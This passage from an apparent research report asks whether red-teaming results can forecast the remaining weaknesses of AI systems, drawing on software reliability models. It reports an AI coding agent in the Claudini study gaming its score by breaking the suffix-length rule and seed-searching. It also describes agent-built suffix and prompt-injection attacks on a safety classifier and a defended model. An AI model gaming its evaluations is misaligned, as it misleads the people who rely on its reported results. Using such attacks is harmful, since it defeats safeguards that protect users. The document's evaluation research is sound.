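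In almost four years, a dozen newer attacks broke only 162 more of the 10,000 digits, and almost half of that gain came in the first seven months. The gap between the organizers' own baselines was larger than the whole gain, since a single run of their search broke 7.48% of the digits and 50 restarts broke 10.38%. A prediction in August 2018 that both curves had leveled off would have been wrong by less than one percentage point on each. This is the best evidence that rounds of adaptive attack can converge, and that an early result can predict a much later one.

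The prediction would have failed if it had been based on attacks with less access to the classifier. While the weights were secret, attackers had to make adversarial examples on other networks and hope they transferred. The best such attack on the photograph classifier, made by the contest's organizers, reached a failure rate of 36.6% in July 2017. No outside entry had beaten it when this part of the contest closed in December. Once the weights were public, a standard attack reached 53%.

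*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) tested an attack that could query the same classifier but didn't use its weights. The attack also reached 53%, with an average of 569 queries per success. The 36.6% had been the limit only for attackers who could neither see the weights nor query the network. A curve that levels off under one threat model is therefore weak evidence of what attackers with more access could achieve.

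### Cases where the true rate is known

A flat curve can also mean that every attacker has the same blind spot, or that people have lost interest. For some small networks, a verifier can determine whether any adversarial examples remain. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) works on networks built from units that either pass on their input or output zero, as many networks are. Fixing which units pass on their input makes the whole network a linear function, which is easy to analyze. The verifier represents each uncertain unit by a variable that can be 0 or 1, then searches the combinations, discarding whole groups when it can prove that they contain no adversarial example. It ends with either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

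For one digit classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 10% of its range, the verifier found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved that the rest had none. L* is therefore exactly 4.38% for those images and that limit. Across the networks tested, the verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did, even in these easy conditions.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared groups of attacks with an exact solver on small networks that classify digits and photographs. It measured the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example, and concluded that strong attacks can determine very accurately, though without a guarantee, whether an image is safe. It also points out that an inexact attack can still be useful, because an evaluator could correct for one that always overestimated the distance by, say,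 10%. The record of broken defenses shows no such constant error across defenses, but a correction might work within a group of similar networks. The comparison left out the images for which the solver could not find the exact distance, about 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs. If those were the hardest images to attack, the comparison made the attacks look better than they were.

Exact verification quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. A cheaper method proves that some images are safe and leaves the others undecided. If C is the share of images that the classifier provably gets right under every allowed change, then

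L(A) ≤ L* ≤ 1 − C.

Attacks give a lower limit on the true failure rate, and proofs give an upper one. Croce and Hein attacked a digit classifier whose developers had trained it to make such proofs easier. The proofs covered 93.32% of images, so the true failure rate was at most 6.68%. AutoAttack reached 6.04%, so it found at least nine-tenths of the failures. The developers' own attack had reached 3.62% and may have found only a little over half. RobustBench lists a photograph classifier with even closer limits, 67.36% and 67.76%.

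Provable networks of this kind are less accurate on ordinary inputs. The photograph classifier gets only 45% of unaltered images right, while the leaders on the same list get more than 93%. Training that makes a network easy to analyze may also make it easy to attack efficiently, so attacks on other networks could miss more failures.

### Why language models are harder

These were all favorable cases. The network stayed the same, so each new attack added to the results of the last. The attacker could make only a bounded set of changes, which a proof could cover completely. The gradient was a good guide to adversarial examples, and nobody needed a judge to decide whether a label was wrong.

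Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has lost these advantages. A revised version of their paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Attacks on images need a limit on pixel changes because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. A jailbreak counts as a success whatever input produced it, so attackers face no similar limit. They can use role-play, long inputs or apparent gibberish, and can even retrain a model whose weights are public.

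Searching this space is also difficult. No formula defines a harmful answer, so automated attacks usually maximize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. An attacker also cannot change text by tiny amounts, as one can a pixel, because it consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). Rando and colleagues consider the searches close to random, and say that human experts often find the best attacks. The developers of many leading models update them without notice, and may add tools that give attackers new ways in, so two rounds of attack may not have tested the same defense.

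Rando and colleagues also point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. This answers researchers who think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. Those researchers reason that a model must never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, whereas a classifier has to give each label in the right cases and only those. In response to the claim that newer models are clearly harder to attack, Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true of average attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest.

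A third response is to restrict the problem, for instance by letting the attacker add only a short text of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favor well-defined problems like this for scientific work. A restriction would give L* a clear meaning and might allow results to level off. But L* would then describe only attackers who keep to the restriction, which real attackers have no reason to do.

The argument that there is no natural limit is hard to dispute. The claim that automated search is weak has held up less well, partly because of the search Nasr and colleagues used in 2025 and partly because AI agents can now improve the search algorithms.

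### AI agents that write attacks

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI coding agents develop new attack algorithms for language models. Each algorithm searches for a suffix, a short string of tokens that makes the model produce a chosen output when added to the input. An agent starts with 33 published algorithms and their results. It writes a new one, runs it with a fixed amount of compute, studies the score, and repeats this about 100 times. The researchers then test the algorithms on targets the agent has not seen.

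This is the kind of restricted problem that Rando and colleagues recommend. The model is fixed, the suffix has a set length, and the score is calculated as the negative log-probability that the model gives to the chosen output. The algorithms need the model's gradient, so outsiders can use them directly only on models with public weights, but developers can also use them on their own models.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published algorithm got 47.5% of these 40 requests past the model. The agent ran twice from the same starting point, and its best algorithms from the two runs got 75% and 80% past. These two algorithms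 had very different designs, so together they may have got more than 80% of the requests past the model.

The first version of the paper gave lower figures for the same model, at most 10% for published algorithms and up to 40% for the agent's. The published algorithms had not changed, so the test conditions probably had. The difference shows how much a measured rate can depend on the set-up, and it means the two versions' figures are not two points on one discovery curve.

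In another experiment, the agents developed attack algorithms by trying to make small models output random tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. The attacker had to make the model print one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, although the agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. The best published algorithm reached 82%, even after the researchers tuned its settings with a standard optimization program.

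The tuning produced a misleading plateau. The researchers gave the program 100 trials on each of 25 published algorithms. Its results kept improving on the practice targets but stalled on new ones. The agent beat the best tuned algorithm on its sixth attempt, and by its 82nd it had cut the loss to about a tenth. An evaluator who saw only the tuned algorithms could have concluded that this kind of attack had reached its limit.

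The agents mostly recombined ideas from published algorithms and adjusted their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new method. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 when it started with the full library of algorithms and 2.12 when it started with one old algorithm. These experiments show that a known family of attacks can be made much stronger than its published results suggest. They are weaker evidence that agents will discover new families, such as the long conversations in the invented chatbot example.

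The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude made the suffix longer than allowed and searched for random seeds that happened to score well, which improved the practice score but not the results on new requests. Anyone who plots a discovery curve from an agent's work therefore needs to hide some targets from the agent.

Agents also cannot yet replace the people who analyze and break defenses one at a time. On AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark of 75 defenses for image classifiers, the best agents had a 21% success rate against real defenses and 75% against ones written as exercises, according to *Claudini*. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which is now only partly true.

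Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defense should, at a minimum, have to withstand attacks developed by agents. They regard their own results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. If they are right, any suite of attacks will soon be incomplete, because a better agent can extend it with some computing time. Reports of a failure rate measured this way need to include the date, agent, starting library and budget, since a later agent could raise the rate without any change to the defense.

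## How do software reliability growth models estimate remaining faults?

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1970s. Testers ran a program until it misbehaved (a failure), programmers repaired the defect in the code that caused it (a fault), and testing resumed. Failures became rarer, but testers couldn't try every input, so they didn't know how many faults were left. In a typical log from *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), the first five of 24 failures came two hours apart on average, and the last five about six hours apart. Reliability growth models extend the trend in logs like this.

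Managers mainly wanted to know when they could stop testing and release the program. Farr's *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (1983), written at a US Navy center that developed software for submarine missiles, says an estimate could also help a manager decide where to assign a limited number of testers. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates in Electronic Switching* (1988), which discusses AT&T telephone switches that ran on several million lines of code, says it could help plan how many people would be needed to handle customers' problems after release.

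### Models with equal faults

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models in 1972, while working at McDonnell Douglas on Navy software and parts of the Apollo program. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures independently at the same constant rate φ, and that programmers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it shows itself. At first the program fails at rate φN. Each repair removes one fault and lowers the rate by φ. Before the i-th failure, i − 1 faults have gone, so the rate is

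φ(N − i + 1).

The average wait for the next failure is 1 divided by the program's current failure rate. If a program has ten faults and each causes a failure every ten hours on average, the program initially fails about once an hour. After nine of the faults are fixed, it fails about once every ten hours.

Neither N nor φ is known, so the analyst looks for the pair of values that would make the recorded waits most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Let x₁ to xₙ be the waits and T their sum. For any candidate N, the best φ is

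φ = n / (NT − Σ(i − 1)xᵢ),

and a computer can try different values of N until it finds the best pair. Farr describes two ways in which this goes wrong. If the later waits are no longer than the earlier ones, the best estimate of N is infinite, because the log gives no sign that the faults are running out. If the later waits are much longer, the estimate tends to land very close to n, the number already found, and the program looks almost free of faults when many may remain.

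Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 has the same shape, but the total is an average instead of a fixed number. Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t, and a the expected number that unlimited testing would find. Discoveries come at a rate proportional to what is left:

dm/dt = b(a − m), with m(0) = 0.

The undiscovered remainder, a − m, therefore shrinks by the same proportion in every equal period. It equals ae^(−bt), which gives

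m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

This curve rises steeply, then flattens toward the asymptote a. The number of faults found in each period varies around the curve as a Poisson variable, the usual description of random events such as calls arriving at a switchboard. Pai (2013) notes in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that the two models are mathematically equivalent except for what the total means.

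*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives an example of the estimates a manager would receive after testers had found 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time. The exponential curve gave an estimated eventual total of 105 failures, with 95% limits of 101 and 115. It also gave an estimate that the failure rate would fall to the target after about five more failures and five more hours of testing. The limits account for chance in the failure times, but not for the possibility that the program's faults follow a different curve.

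### Models with unequal faults

Some faults are in code that runs constantly, and others appear only with a rare combination of inputs. Testing finds the easy faults first, so those that remain are harder to find than the average fault was at the start.

Littlewood's model (1981) gives each fault its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. A fault with rate φ escapes detection until time t with probability e^(−φt). Averaging this over the distribution gives (1 + βt)^(−α), where α and β describe how the rates are spread. With γ faults in total, the expected number found is

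m(t) = γ(1 − (1 + βt)^(−α)).

There is still an asymptote, γ, but the curve can take far longer to approach it than an exponential one.

Musa and Okumoto made a different assumption in 1984, that each repair helps less than the last. The failure rate starts at λ₀ and falls by a constant percentage with each fault found, so after m faults it is λ₀e^(−θm). Setting dm/dt equal to this and solving gives

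m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt).

A logarithm grows without limit, so the model has no asymptote. Musa and Ackerman recommend the model for programs whose users do a few things very often and many things rarely.

The oldest of these curves comes from hardware. Duane, studying equipment developed at General Electric, plotted failures per hour of testing against total hours, both on logarithmic scales, and found roughly straight lines. That pattern corresponds to a power law, m(t) = ct^k. If k is below 1, failures become rarer, though their total again has no limit. Later users of the model treated the counts as Poisson variables, which gives a simple maximum likelihood estimate of k, equal to n divided by the sum of ln(tₙ/tᵢ) over the recorded failure times tᵢ.

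| Model | What happens to the failure rate | Limit on faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski-Moranda | Falls by the same amount with each repair | N |
| Goel-Okumoto | Falls in proportion to the expected number of faults left | a |
| Littlewood | Falls quickly at first, then slowly as the hard faults remain | γ |
| Musa-Okumoto | Falls by the same percentage with each fault found | None |
| Duane | Falls as a power of testing time | None |

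All five models share some assumptions. Testers choose inputs in roughly the way that users will, the faults do not affect each other, and repairs introduce no new faults. (Musa also developed versions that allow for imperfect repair.)

### One record, four forecasts

Suppose a developer pays a red team to look for weaknesses in its chatbot over four equal rounds. The team counts distinct breaks, meaning attacks that exploit different weaknesses, and its running totals are 30, 44, 53 and 60. It found fewer new breaks in each round than in the one before, so a reliability growth model seems suitable.

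The Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 65 and e^(−b) = 0.55 stays within about 1.3 of each of the four totals and implies that about five breaks remain. The Musa-Okumoto curve, 27.3 ln(1 + 2t), matches them all to the nearest whole number and grows without limit. The table also includes a Littlewood curve with γ = 90, β = 0.5 and α = 1, and a Duane curve, 30√t.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
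|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30 | 44 | 53 | 60 | | | |
| Goel-Okumoto | 29 | 45 | 54 | 59 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Littlewood | 30 | 45 | 54 | 60 | 75 | 88 | 90 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 30 | 44 | 53 | 60 | 83 | 145 | None |
| Duane | 30 | 42 | 52 | 60 | 95 | 300 | None |

The logarithmic curve fits best, but this is weak evidence for it, because even if the Goel-Okumoto curve were correct, chance alone would make it fit worse than it does here more than half the time. One more round would not show which curve is correct either. The four curves predict between three and seven new breaks in round five, and a Poisson count with a mean of five often varies across that whole range.

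Even an analyst who was certain of the exponential family could not rule out thirty more breaks. The maximum likelihood estimate of a is about 68 instead of 65, and an approximate 95% interval for it reaches about 94.

The analyst therefore largely determines the asymptote by choosing the formula. Miller (1991) makes the general case in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, in a paper with Ariela Sofer. If testing is random and unchanging and every repair is immediate and perfect, the failure rate must fall ever more gradually. But almost any curve with this shape could be the true one, so they conclude that a forecast from a single family "cannot be justified."

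Part of their condition is easy to apply to the red team. The rounds found 30, 14, 9 and 7 new breaks. Suppose these are exact averages, and that the yield can only fall, by no more each time than the time before. The last drop was 2, so the fastest possible decline is 5, 3, 1 and then nothing, for a final total of 69. In the slowest, the yield stays at 7 forever. By round ten the total could be anywhere from 69 to 102, and beyond that the upper end has no limit. (The exponential curve's forecast of 65 is below this range because that curve doesn't pass exactly through the totals.)

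Miller and Sofer also simulated what happens when an analyst picks the wrong model family. Each simulated program produced about 40 failures on average, and the models were used to predict how many more would occur if testing ran a quarter longer. For a set of programs that followed Duane's law, the correct number was 2.7, but the exponential model predicted 0.5 on average. For a set that followed the exponential law, the correct number was 1.5, but Duane's model predicted 5.6. Estimating an asymptote requires a much longer forecast than these, because it extrapolates over unlimited time.

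There is a serious argument on the other side. Lyu points out that if the number of faults is finite, every possible curve is approximately exponential when the faults have similar rates. For N faults whose rates have mean φ and variance s²,

m(t) ≈ N(1 − e^(−φt)) − ½Ns²t²e^(−φt).

The first term is the exponential model, which Lyu sees as one reason that model has worked well in many applications. But the second term grows with the variance of the rates. In the Littlewood curve above, the rates vary by as much as their average, and the limit is 90 instead of 65. Attacks probably vary more than that, since some succeed on the first try and others need hundreds of queries or a new idea. So the exponential model is likely to underestimate how many breaks remain.

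Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a curve to the first 14 days of an IBM failure record. The curve only got steeper over those days, but when Huynh extended it to 21 days, it began to flatten at about day 14.6, just after the data ended. The calculation is correct, but the flattening comes from the formula, and the recorded failures are no evidence that the real failures would slow down. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure for deciding how many bends like this the underlying process has. On 200 simulated records of a difficult kind, it gave a single definite answer 22 times, and half of those answers were wrong.

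### Treating attacks as faults

No published study seems to have fitted a software reliability growth model to red-teaming results. Whether a developer could use these models that way depends on how well their assumptions about software faults hold for attacks.

Software reliability growth models apply best to adaptive attacks when a program attacks an unchanging AI model with random variations of a prompt. Each target then has a fixed chance of breaking per try, just as each software fault has a fixed rate of causing failures. Musa and Ackerman advise engineers to ignore repeat failures from a fault they have not yet repaired, so the lack of repairs does no harm. Some targets are harder to break than others, which makes Littlewood's model a more natural choice than Goel and Okumoto's.

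A software manager cares about *a* minus the number of faults already found, because programmers have repaired those. If nobody has repaired the chatbot, however, all 60 known breaks still work, so the relevant total is *a* itself.

**What counts as a fault.** In software, two failures have the same cause if one repair to the code stops both. A jailbreak rarely has such a definite cause, so analysts must choose what to count as a fault, and there are several candidates. Individual prompts are a poor choice because their number has no meaningful limit. Attack families are closer to faults, but two analysts may disagree about whether a role-play inside a long conversation is a new family or a mixture of two old ones.

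Targets are the easiest to count, and their total is known. Suppose the counts of 30, 44, 53 and 60 were broken requests from a list of 100. The Musa-Okumoto curve would pass 100 in round 19, so it can't be right in the long run. A Littlewood curve with γ = 100, β = 0.64 and α = 0.72 gives 30, 45, 54 and 60, and predicts that every request eventually breaks. The same four results are therefore consistent with a true failure rate of either 65% or 100%.

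Targets also break in groups, whereas Jelinski and Moranda assume that faults are independent. One new method can break dozens of requests in an afternoon, which raises the count by far more than a Poisson model would predict. Requests also differ in severity. Farr suggests fitting separate models to critical and minor errors, and a developer could do the same for requests about weapons and requests for rude jokes, although each model would then have less data.

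The early software models measured testing effort in calendar time. In 1975 Musa argued for processor time, since a program that isn't running can't fail, and Lyu reports substantial evidence that this change improved the models. Staff hours or the number of test cases can substitute for processor time.

Red teams could measure effort in queries, computing time, hours of work or money, but none of these corresponds to a constant amount of attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, each limited to 120 samples. The one that only sampled reached an average success rate of 55.9%, while the one that updated its parameters during the attack reached 72.4%. If a red team switched from the first attacker to the second between rounds, the curve would steepen for reasons unrelated to the number of breaks remaining.

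The choice of unit can also change the estimate. In the earlier invented chatbot example, the first three rounds broke 5, 12 and 0 new requests out of 100. If each round counts as one unit of effort, the Goel-Okumoto model estimates that about 23 requests can be broken in total. But the third round used ten times as many tries as the second. If tries are the unit, and the first two rounds used the same number, the estimate falls to 17, the number already broken.

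All the models treat each fault as discoverable from the start, with a positive and constant chance of discovery throughout testing. The same chatbot's fourth round, in which long conversations broke 40 more requests, violated that assumption. With this round included and each round counted as one unit, the Goel-Okumoto model has no finite estimate, because the yield is no longer falling. The analyst can at least see this failure, whereas after round three the model had given an ordinary-looking answer.

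Musa allowed for imperfect repair with a factor B, the average number of faults removed per failure. In the projects Farr cites, B was between 0.94 and 1.00, so nearly every repair worked. A developer who blocks only the exact wording of a jailbreak may have a B close to zero, because a paraphrase still works. Retraining the model might fix a whole family of jailbreaks at once, or weaken the model's resistance to other attacks. A single curve fitted to the breaks found before and after retraining would then have no clear meaning.

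Repairs can also expose weaknesses that testers could not reach before. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) compare a software bug to a closed door, because nobody can encounter the bugs behind it until someone fixes it. They argue that these hidden bugs add little to users' risk, since no more users can reach them than reach the door. In layered AI safeguards, a filter that stops nearly every attack also hides the weaknesses of the model behind it, but one attacker who finds a way through can share it with everyone else.

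Software testers can make testing resemble use by choosing inputs in proportion to how often users will need them. Engineers call the list of these frequencies an operational profile. Even with a profile, testers often skip repetitive cases to save time and correct for it afterwards. In their example, Musa and Ackerman assume that the program would fail half as often in use as in testing.

No comparable profile exists for attackers, and one would not stay accurate for long. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas observe that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. This is true for ordinary users, who have no reason to look for the menu. Attackers do have a reason, and after the first success, most attacks may begin there.

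## How accurate have reliability growth forecasts been?

Reliability growth models have often forecast a program's next few failures well, provided that the analyst first compared several models on that program's own record. The models cannot show, within any practical testing time, that a program almost never fails. The record for security holes is mixed. In some software, reports of new holes became rarer over the years, while in other software they rose and fell with the effort people put into looking. Forecasts of a final total are the hardest to check, because nobody tests for long enough to reach it.

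### Scoring forecasts one failure at a time

*Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) developed ways to tell which of several conflicting forecasts to trust. A close fit to past failures is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, because the analyst chose the curve to fit them. So each model has to be tested on later failures that were not used to fit it.

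The analyst fits the model to the first i − 1 waits between failures, which gives a probability distribution for the next wait. When the next failure happens, the analyst records the probability that the model had given to a wait that short or shorter:

uᵢ = F̂ᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the actual wait and F̂ᵢ is the forecast distribution. The analyst then adds xᵢ to the data, refits the model and repeats the process. Suppose the model forecasts an exponential wait with a mean of ten hours. If the program fails after two hours, u is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18. If it runs for 30 hours, u is 0.95.

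Correct forecasts produce u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a fifth of them below 0.2. If half are below 0.2, the program keeps failing sooner than the model forecasts, so the model is too optimistic. The values can still be evenly spread if the model was too optimistic early on and too pessimistic later. A second score, the prequential likelihood, helps with this. It is the product of the probability densities that a model gave to the observed waits, and of two models, the one with the higher product has forecast better so far.

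No model predicted best on every program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that an analyst cannot pick the right model for a program in advance but can run many models and gradually learn which to trust. On real failure records, the Jelinski-Moranda model fitted by maximum likelihood gave some extremely poor predictions, while some other models predicted quite well.

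Littlewood and other colleagues later used the same scores to correct a model's forecasts, a method they called recalibration. If half of a model's past scores were below 0.2, and the model now gives a 20% chance of failure within two hours, the analyst changes this to 50%. In general, the analyst replaces the forecast F̂ᵢ with G(F̂ᵢ), where G(u) is the share of earlier scores at or below u. Recalibration often made forecasts more accurate and reduced disagreement between models.

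However, it can only correct an error that recurs. In the invented chatbot example, the Goel-Okumoto model fitted to the first three rounds would have forecast about two newly broken requests in round four, when there were actually 40, and nobody could have foreseen the error from earlier scores. Four rounds also provide very few scores, whereas software engineers often have a hundred or more failures to work with.

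Littlewood and Strigini add that a forecast applies only to the conditions of the test. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a forecast for one set of conditions into a forecast for another. So a red team that correctly forecasts its own next success hasn't shown how often other attackers will succeed.

### Faults that almost never show up

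Adams (1984) studied faults in large IBM systems to decide whether customers should install repairs before a fault caused them trouble. About a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. IBM could learn of such faults only because many machines ran the same software. Most of the benefit of early repair came from a small number of faults that caused errors often, and customers usually ran into those soon after release.

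Testing also improves reliability more slowly once the frequent faults are gone. Littlewood and Strigini report that a military-style command and control system had run for 6,380 time units by its 40th failure and 74,364 by its 130th, almost twelve times as long. Over the same period, its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test systems such as aircraft controls. If a system just meets a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need about 114 years.

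Butler and Finelli then asked whether a growth model could shorten the testing time, using six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.077% after the sixth. They fitted a curve in which each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter, and extended it to the required level. By this projection, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

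These figures depend on the fitted curve being exactly right, and for that program it looks too optimistic. The curve puts the next fault's failure rate at a twelfth of the last observed rate, although none of the last three repairs had cut the rate by as much as half.

What if the program never fails during the test? Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally likely. A program with rate λ runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀). Averaging over every possible rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

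∫e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run without failure for some period has even odds of lasting the same period again. After a thousand hours without failure, it has only a 9% chance of lasting another ten thousand. An observer with good reason to expect a reliable program can claim better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from that prior belief. In one example, a tester who runs the program for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed, before the test began, that the program would last that long.

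Developers of AI systems rarely need to show a failure rate of one in a billion, so they can learn more from feasible tests than aircraft engineers can. But if a filter blocks 10,000 attacks drawn from one source, an observer with no other information should still give it only even odds of blocking all of the next 10,000 from that source.

### A bound that needs no curve

The growth models in the last section need a formula for how quickly faults run out. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, avoid this by asking how bad the remaining faults could be. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate λ, and programmers repair it the first time it does. It survives a test of length T with probability e^(−λT). If it survives, it goes on causing failures at rate λ, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after the test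 is

λe^(−λT).

A fault with a high rate contributes little because testers have almost certainly found it. A fault with a very low rate contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case is in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives e^(−λT)(1 − λT), which is zero at λ = 1/T, and substituting this value gives a maximum of 1/(eT). If the program started with N faults that act separately, their total expected contribution is at most

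N/(eT).

For example, suppose a chatbot starts with 20 separate weaknesses, and its developer makes 10,000 test attempts and repairs each weakness as soon as it appears. The expected attack success rate afterwards is at most 20/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.074% per attempt. This limit applies to the average, so a particular chatbot can do worse. A single worst-case weakness has a 37% chance of surviving the test, and if it does, it causes one failure per 10,000 attempts on average, almost three times its expected contribution.

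The limit rises to Nd/(eT) if programmers repair each fault only after it has caused d failures. IBM reportedly repaired mainframe faults the eighth time customers reported them. With d = 8, the chatbot's limit would be about 0.59%.

The bound can also be tighter if the analyst knows how the faults' failure rates are distributed. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that the logarithms of the rates often follow a bell curve. They cite fits to seven IBM and Stratus operating systems in which one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 13 to 33 in the failure rate. With a spread in the middle of that range, the bound falls by almost two-thirds. A developer would need evidence that the weaknesses in a chatbot vary in the same way before using the tighter bound.

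The number of faults, N, is a bigger problem. Software engineers can estimate it from the number of lines of code and past experience, but there is no similar way to estimate how many weaknesses a trained model has. The result also depends heavily on N. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case formula gives a program with one fault at least a 75% chance of running without failure for another period as long as the test. With five faults, that minimum falls to 24%.

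The bound fails against an attacker who searches for the fault. The expression λe^(−λT) assumes stable inputs, meaning that use triggers the fault at the same rate λ as testing does. If the attacker instead triggers it at rate μ, the fault's expected contribution becomes μe^(−λT). If the testers never try anything that could trigger the fault, λ is zero, so the fault is certain to survive and contributes μ however long the test lasted.

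The argument still gives a limit, kN/(eT), if attackers trigger each weakness at most k times as often as the testers did. A red team could make this assumption plausible for attackers who use its own methods faster or more skillfully. But no finite k satisfies the assumption for a family of attacks that the red team never tried, such as the long conversations in round four.

### When attackers and testers have the same tools

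In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson applied the same kind of reasoning to whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. In a large program with many bugs, the failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is roughly K/t, where K depends on the original quality of the code. If hiding the source makes every bug h times harder to find, attackers succeed 1/h as often. But if the testers also worked without the source, their t hours were worth only t/h, which raises the failure rate to hK/t. The two effects cancel, so the attackers' success rate is K/t either way.

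The cancellation depends on testers and attackers having the same access. If the testers can read the source and the attackers can't, the rate is K/(ht). The developer of a closed AI model could gain a similar advantage by giving its red team the weights and the defense's design.

Anderson lists several reasons why real attackers may do better than the formula predicts. If a program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours on average to cause a failure, the program fails about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs about a thousand hours to find a bug. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about a thousand bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker found.

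Anderson also points out that one person may test a program until it appears very reliable, and then a second tester quickly finds several bugs. The first tester's curve had leveled off because that person kept trying similar things, and the same can happen in rounds of attack.

### Curves fitted to security holes

Vulnerability discovery models are growth curves fitted to the dates on which people reported security holes. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), used one to ask whether researchers should disclose the holes they find. Disclosure leads to a repair, but it also tells attackers about the hole while many machines still lack that repair. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after disclosure, C_priv the extra cost if criminals find the hole first and exploit it in secret, and p the chance that somebody finds it again. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

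p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, p has to be above 80%. Rescorla reasoned that if people find holes in random order, p cannot exceed the share of all holes that they eventually find, and used the Goel-Okumoto model to estimate the total number of holes. The two programs with the longest records were the operating systems Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Their holes ran out more slowly than ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel, which lasted 1.8 years on average in another study. Rescorla could not exclude a constant rate of discovery. At a constant rate, the cumulative count of holes follows a straight line, which has no asymptote, so these data could not establish a total.

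*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reported a more encouraging result from a longer record. It studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work, over seven and a half years from 1998, and separated security holes in the original code from those introduced by later changes. This tests a growth model better than a raw count of reports does, because the original code contained a fixed stock of holes. That code made up 61% of the latest version and accounted for 62% of the reported holes. The study found strong statistical evidence that reports of these original holes were becoming rarer, although the decline was slow.

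*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable with time, though newer code was not necessarily more secure when developers wrote it. The decline seen in the early OpenBSD data therefore continued for another 15 years, but predicting a decline is much easier than predicting the level at which it ends.

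The number of vulnerability reports can also depend on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. They found no decline in the rate of repairs, although they had expected one as the easy vulnerabilities ran out. For Mozilla, the number of people contributing repairs changed in proportion to the number of repairs, so a curve of repairs against calendar time would partly have measured how many people were contributing.

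The encryption library OpenSSL shows more clearly how low vulnerability counts can mislead a forecast. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014 and drew attention to the project, code changes per month tripled, and by the end of 2016 the developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The counts before Heartbleed were low because people had searched so little, so a curve fitted to them would have forecast few vulnerabilities.

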